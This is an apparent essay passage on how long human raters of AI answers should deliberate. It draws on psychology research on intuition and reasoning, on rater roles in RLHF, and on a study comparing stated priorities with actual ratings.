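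The researchers later acknowledged that someone who disagrees with a jam expert isn't necessarily wrong, so they used people's own satisfaction as the standard in a follow-up experiment. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let 43 students choose a poster to take home. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break." Of the students who had not analysed the posters, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had written down their reasons.

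Both groups liked their chosen posters about equally at first. When the researchers phoned about 25 days later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied. They averaged -0.26 on a standardised scale, while the other group averaged 0.26. The sample was small, but the difference was statistically significant.

The standard in this experiment is how people felt about a poster after living with it for weeks, which is itself a considered judgment. So the result is evidence against making people justify a choice of this kind, but little evidence against letting them wait. This matters for developers who ask raters to explain their choices, particularly on unfamiliar subjects. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew more.

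The jam experiment also made analysis unusually difficult. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they had to rely on memory, whereas a rater comparing two AI answers can reread both. According to the MIT Press Reader, five students in an early version wrote their reasons after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

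Other evidence against deliberation is mixed. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which deliberating made people's preferences less consistent. In one earlier study by Dijksterhuis, 60% of people who were distracted by anagrams chose the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who deliberated.

Many researchers failed to reproduce that result. *On making the right choice* combined a meta-analysis with a large replication attempt. Among almost 400 participants, about 60% chose the best option, whether or not they had deliberated. In the standard version of these experiments, people deliberate without seeing the list of the cars' features again, so extra time gives them no new information.

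### When a quick judgment is a skilled one

Some people's first impressions are better than most people's careful analysis. Gary Klein long studied experts such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman long studied how intuition goes wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) nevertheless agreed that intuition should be trusted only when the situation offers reliable cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under certain conditions.

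Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies had a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A developer who accepted only ratings with convincing written reasons would have rejected the nurses' judgments.

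Raters of AI answers often lack the second condition. They rate a recipe or a legal argument and never learn whether the cake rose or the argument held up in court. If an employer checks their work against its own labels, they may become good at predicting those labels, which is useful only if the labels are right.

Feedback can also strengthen a mistaken intuition. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting typhoid. He examined the tongues of patients he suspected would develop it but did not wash his hands, so he infected them himself. Testing hurried raters against other hurried raters could similarly reinforce mistaken intuitions.

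Asking raters how sure they feel won't solve this, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Expertise in one part of a job also may not extend to another. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts well but be worse at spotting fraud, and a programmer might recognise a faulty loop at a glance but overlook a security flaw.

Even an expert's quick judgments contain noise, which a statistical model can remove. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. A researcher fitted a simple model to each clinician's diagnoses, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people judge similar cases inconsistently. A reward model trained on experts' quick ratings could have the same advantage. But if the experts consistently gave one cue too much weight, the model would learn to do the same.

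Skilled intuition is a reason to use some quick ratings, but a developer still needs slower evidence to know which ones to trust. The developer could have specialists judge a sample of answers in seconds, then compare their verdicts with test results or outcomes. If the quick verdicts are accurate, paying for an hour of deliberation would waste money.

### Reasoning in defence of a first reaction

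People can use extra time to defend an answer they already prefer. A political party's supporter who dislikes an AI system's summary of the party's record might spend ten minutes looking for errors in that summary and none checking a more flattering one. The resulting judgment would be better argued than a quick one but no fairer.

A good explanation is weak evidence that this hasn't happened. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) used swapped-choice experiments like Wu's to compare the reasons people gave for their real choices with those they gave for choices they had never made. It found very few differences in wording.

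However, people are not always wrong about why they choose. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports five studies in which people made choices and then described how they had made them. Their descriptions were often highly accurate when compared with computer models of the choices, and more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. People may be able to describe how they usually choose, yet still invent a reason when an experimenter misleads them about a particular choice.

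More time doesn't always make people more partisan. Bago and colleagues found no sign of this when people reconsidered news headlines. A developer could reduce the risk further by asking raters to look for the worst error in each answer, including the one they prefer.

### When the first reaction is what matters

The user's immediate experience is much of the purpose of a joke, a warm greeting or a reassuring tone, so a joke that becomes funny only after twenty minutes of thought has probably failed. A panel with an hour to compare replies to a grieving person might prefer the one with more advice, even though the person wanted a few kind words. The extra time would make the panel less like that person. The developer would learn more from people in a similar situation, even if they answered quickly.

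This objection has limits, because a comforting reply can also change what someone does. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, some Claude users later regretted sending messages that the chatbot had drafted. Replacing immediate ratings with later ones, or the reverse, would lose information, because an immediate rating can show whether a reply was comforting and a later one can show whether its advice was good.

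### Whose reflection, and how much?

Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive scrolling assumes that only the reflective self's interests count. One defence of this assumption is that reflection can take impulses into account. Someone planning a diet can allow for how much they enjoy potato chips, but someone reaching for another handful is probably not thinking about next month.

But people don't always give their pleasures enough weight when they reflect. Someone might say in a survey that they want serious documentaries, then enjoy comedies every evening without regret. Their survey answer may reflect who they would like to be, or how they want the researcher to see them. Trusting reflection in general therefore doesn't justify letting it overrule every impulse.

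Reflection also has no natural end point. A rater might change their mind after ten minutes, change it back after an hour and change it again after talking to a friend. One practical rule would be to stop when more reflection changes verdicts no more often than asking again does. Verdicts could still change often under this rule, since people who repeat comparisons of AI answers often choose differently the second time. Developers would also have to decide what raters read and whom they consult, and these choices could influence the verdict as much as the time allowed.

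Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to decide who should settle such questions. He distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the designers' judgments, supply evidence, or exercise authority of their own. Each role implies a different answer to how long raters should think, though Coyne does not propose a rule for this.

If raters stand in for the designers, a good rating is the one the designers would have given. OpenAI's researchers took roughly this view when they trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they chose raters partly for how often they agreed with the researchers. On this view, a rating that matches the designers' is equally good whether it took five seconds or an hour. The designers still have to decide whether the standard is their first reactions or their considered views.

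When raters judge facts, such as the correct dose of a medicine, giving them more time is worthwhile as long as it makes them more accurate. It may not be worthwhile when their ratings are meant to show what a community thinks. If a developer wants to know whether people find a word offensive, a rater who spends an hour studying the word's history may reach a thoughtful conclusion that hardly anyone shares. Coyne recommends choosing raters who represent the community or know its views well, and recording how opinion divides instead of only the majority verdict.

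Raters with authority have a right to decide because of whom they represent, even if no independent standard makes their decision correct. Coyne compares them to a small legislature and suggests this role for questions such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. Their authority is plausible only if they are a random or representative group and the designers accept their decisions. A developer could give such a group more time and information, much as a court does with a jury, but couldn't replace their votes with a prediction of what they would have said after more thought, because the decision would no longer be theirs.

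Horter and colleagues' method gives less weight to choices that an AI judge considers biased. This can be a reasonable way to handle unreliable evidence on factual questions, but it is improper when a representative group has a right to settle the question, because it amounts to discarding votes. Coyne also warns that a company could make itself look less responsible for harm than it is by claiming to defer to outside raters while keeping control of the outcome.

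Users who click a thumbs-up don't clearly fit any of these roles. One user doesn't represent the public, and Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has authority over designers. Users do seem entitled to some say in how a chatbot talks to them, but training on their clicks also changes how it talks to everyone else. Adjusting the style of only the replies a user receives would respect their preference without imposing it on others.

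### What people say they value

Developers might ask people in advance what they value, hoping to avoid choosing between first reactions and later ones. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared such statements with people's ratings of actual answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people said how important various qualities were to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models.

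On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 on average, factual accuracy at 89 and safety at 81. The survey had no question about length, but of the features the researchers measured, length was the most strongly linked to ratings. The table shows the difference in ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, between answers to the same prompt when one feature is one standard deviation higher and the others are equal.

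| Feature of the answer | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 points |
| Similarity to the prompt, a stand-in for relevance | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Cautious phrases, a stand-in for safety | +0.1 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.1 |

On average, participants who gave a quality higher priority did not give detectably more weight to the feature meant to represent it. This could mean that people don't reward what they say they value, but the features were crude. For factual accuracy, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words, which a false answer can contain as easily as a true one.

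The match was closer when the researchers measured how strong other participants thought each model was on each quality. People who gave a quality higher priority tended to give higher ratings to models with a good reputation for it. This link disappeared when the researchers deliberately mismatched priorities and reputations. Stated priorities can therefore reflect what people reward, provided researchers measure the qualities as people perceive them.

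Participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, but they could have been mistaken, and the study did not check whether the answers were true. Someone could therefore sincerely value accuracy and still reward length, believing that they were rewarding accuracy.

Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings, but the relative importance they gave the survey's broad qualities didn't predict this weight. A developer might therefore learn more by asking "Would you have preferred a shorter answer?" than by asking how much someone values conciseness in general.

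People's stated priorities did not detectably improve predictions of which answers they would prefer. A model that ignored individual differences ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The most useful personal information was a person's requests from other conversations, which added only 0.13 percentage points. Participants had a median of six conversations each, so a longer history might help more.

Someone can set their priorities on a survey slider as hastily as they rate an answer, so the difference between the two doesn't directly measure the difference between considered and impulsive judgment. We also can't learn from either what that person would think of a particular answer after checking it.

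### Choosing by task

*Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* describes the choice as a trade-off, with bias as the main risk of intuition and mistakes caused by the task's complexity as the main risk of analysis. For feedback on AI answers, it also matters whether a rater can check the output, whether errors show up later and whether the purpose is the user's immediate experience. The table applies these considerations to five examples.

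| Task | Can a rater check it? | Do errors show up later? | Is immediate experience the purpose? | Suitable feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a medicine dose | Yes, with expertise or a reference work | Yes, but after harm | No | An expert check before anyone relies on it |
| Planning a trip | Partly | Usually, during the trip | No | A check of prices and times, then a rating afterwards |
| Telling a joke | There is little to check | Rarely | Yes | First reactions from the intended audience |
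| Comforting someone | Only factual claims and advice | Sometimes | Largely | An immediate rating of tone and a later one of any advice |
| Forecasting politics in twenty years | Only the reasoning and the facts it uses | Too late to help | No | A careful review that rewards honest uncertainty |

The last example is difficult for any rater. Kahneman and Klein cite research by Philip Tetlock, who found that experienced experts made long-term political forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers did. An extra hour might help a rater find a factual error in such a forecast, but it is unlikely to help them judge whether the forecast will come true.

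A single answer can also combine several tasks. If someone frightened by a diagnosis asks about a medicine, the reply needs a correct dose and a reassuring tone. A pharmacist can check the dose slowly, while people who have been in a similar situation react to the tone. Using different raters would keep a first reaction to the answer from influencing the slower check.
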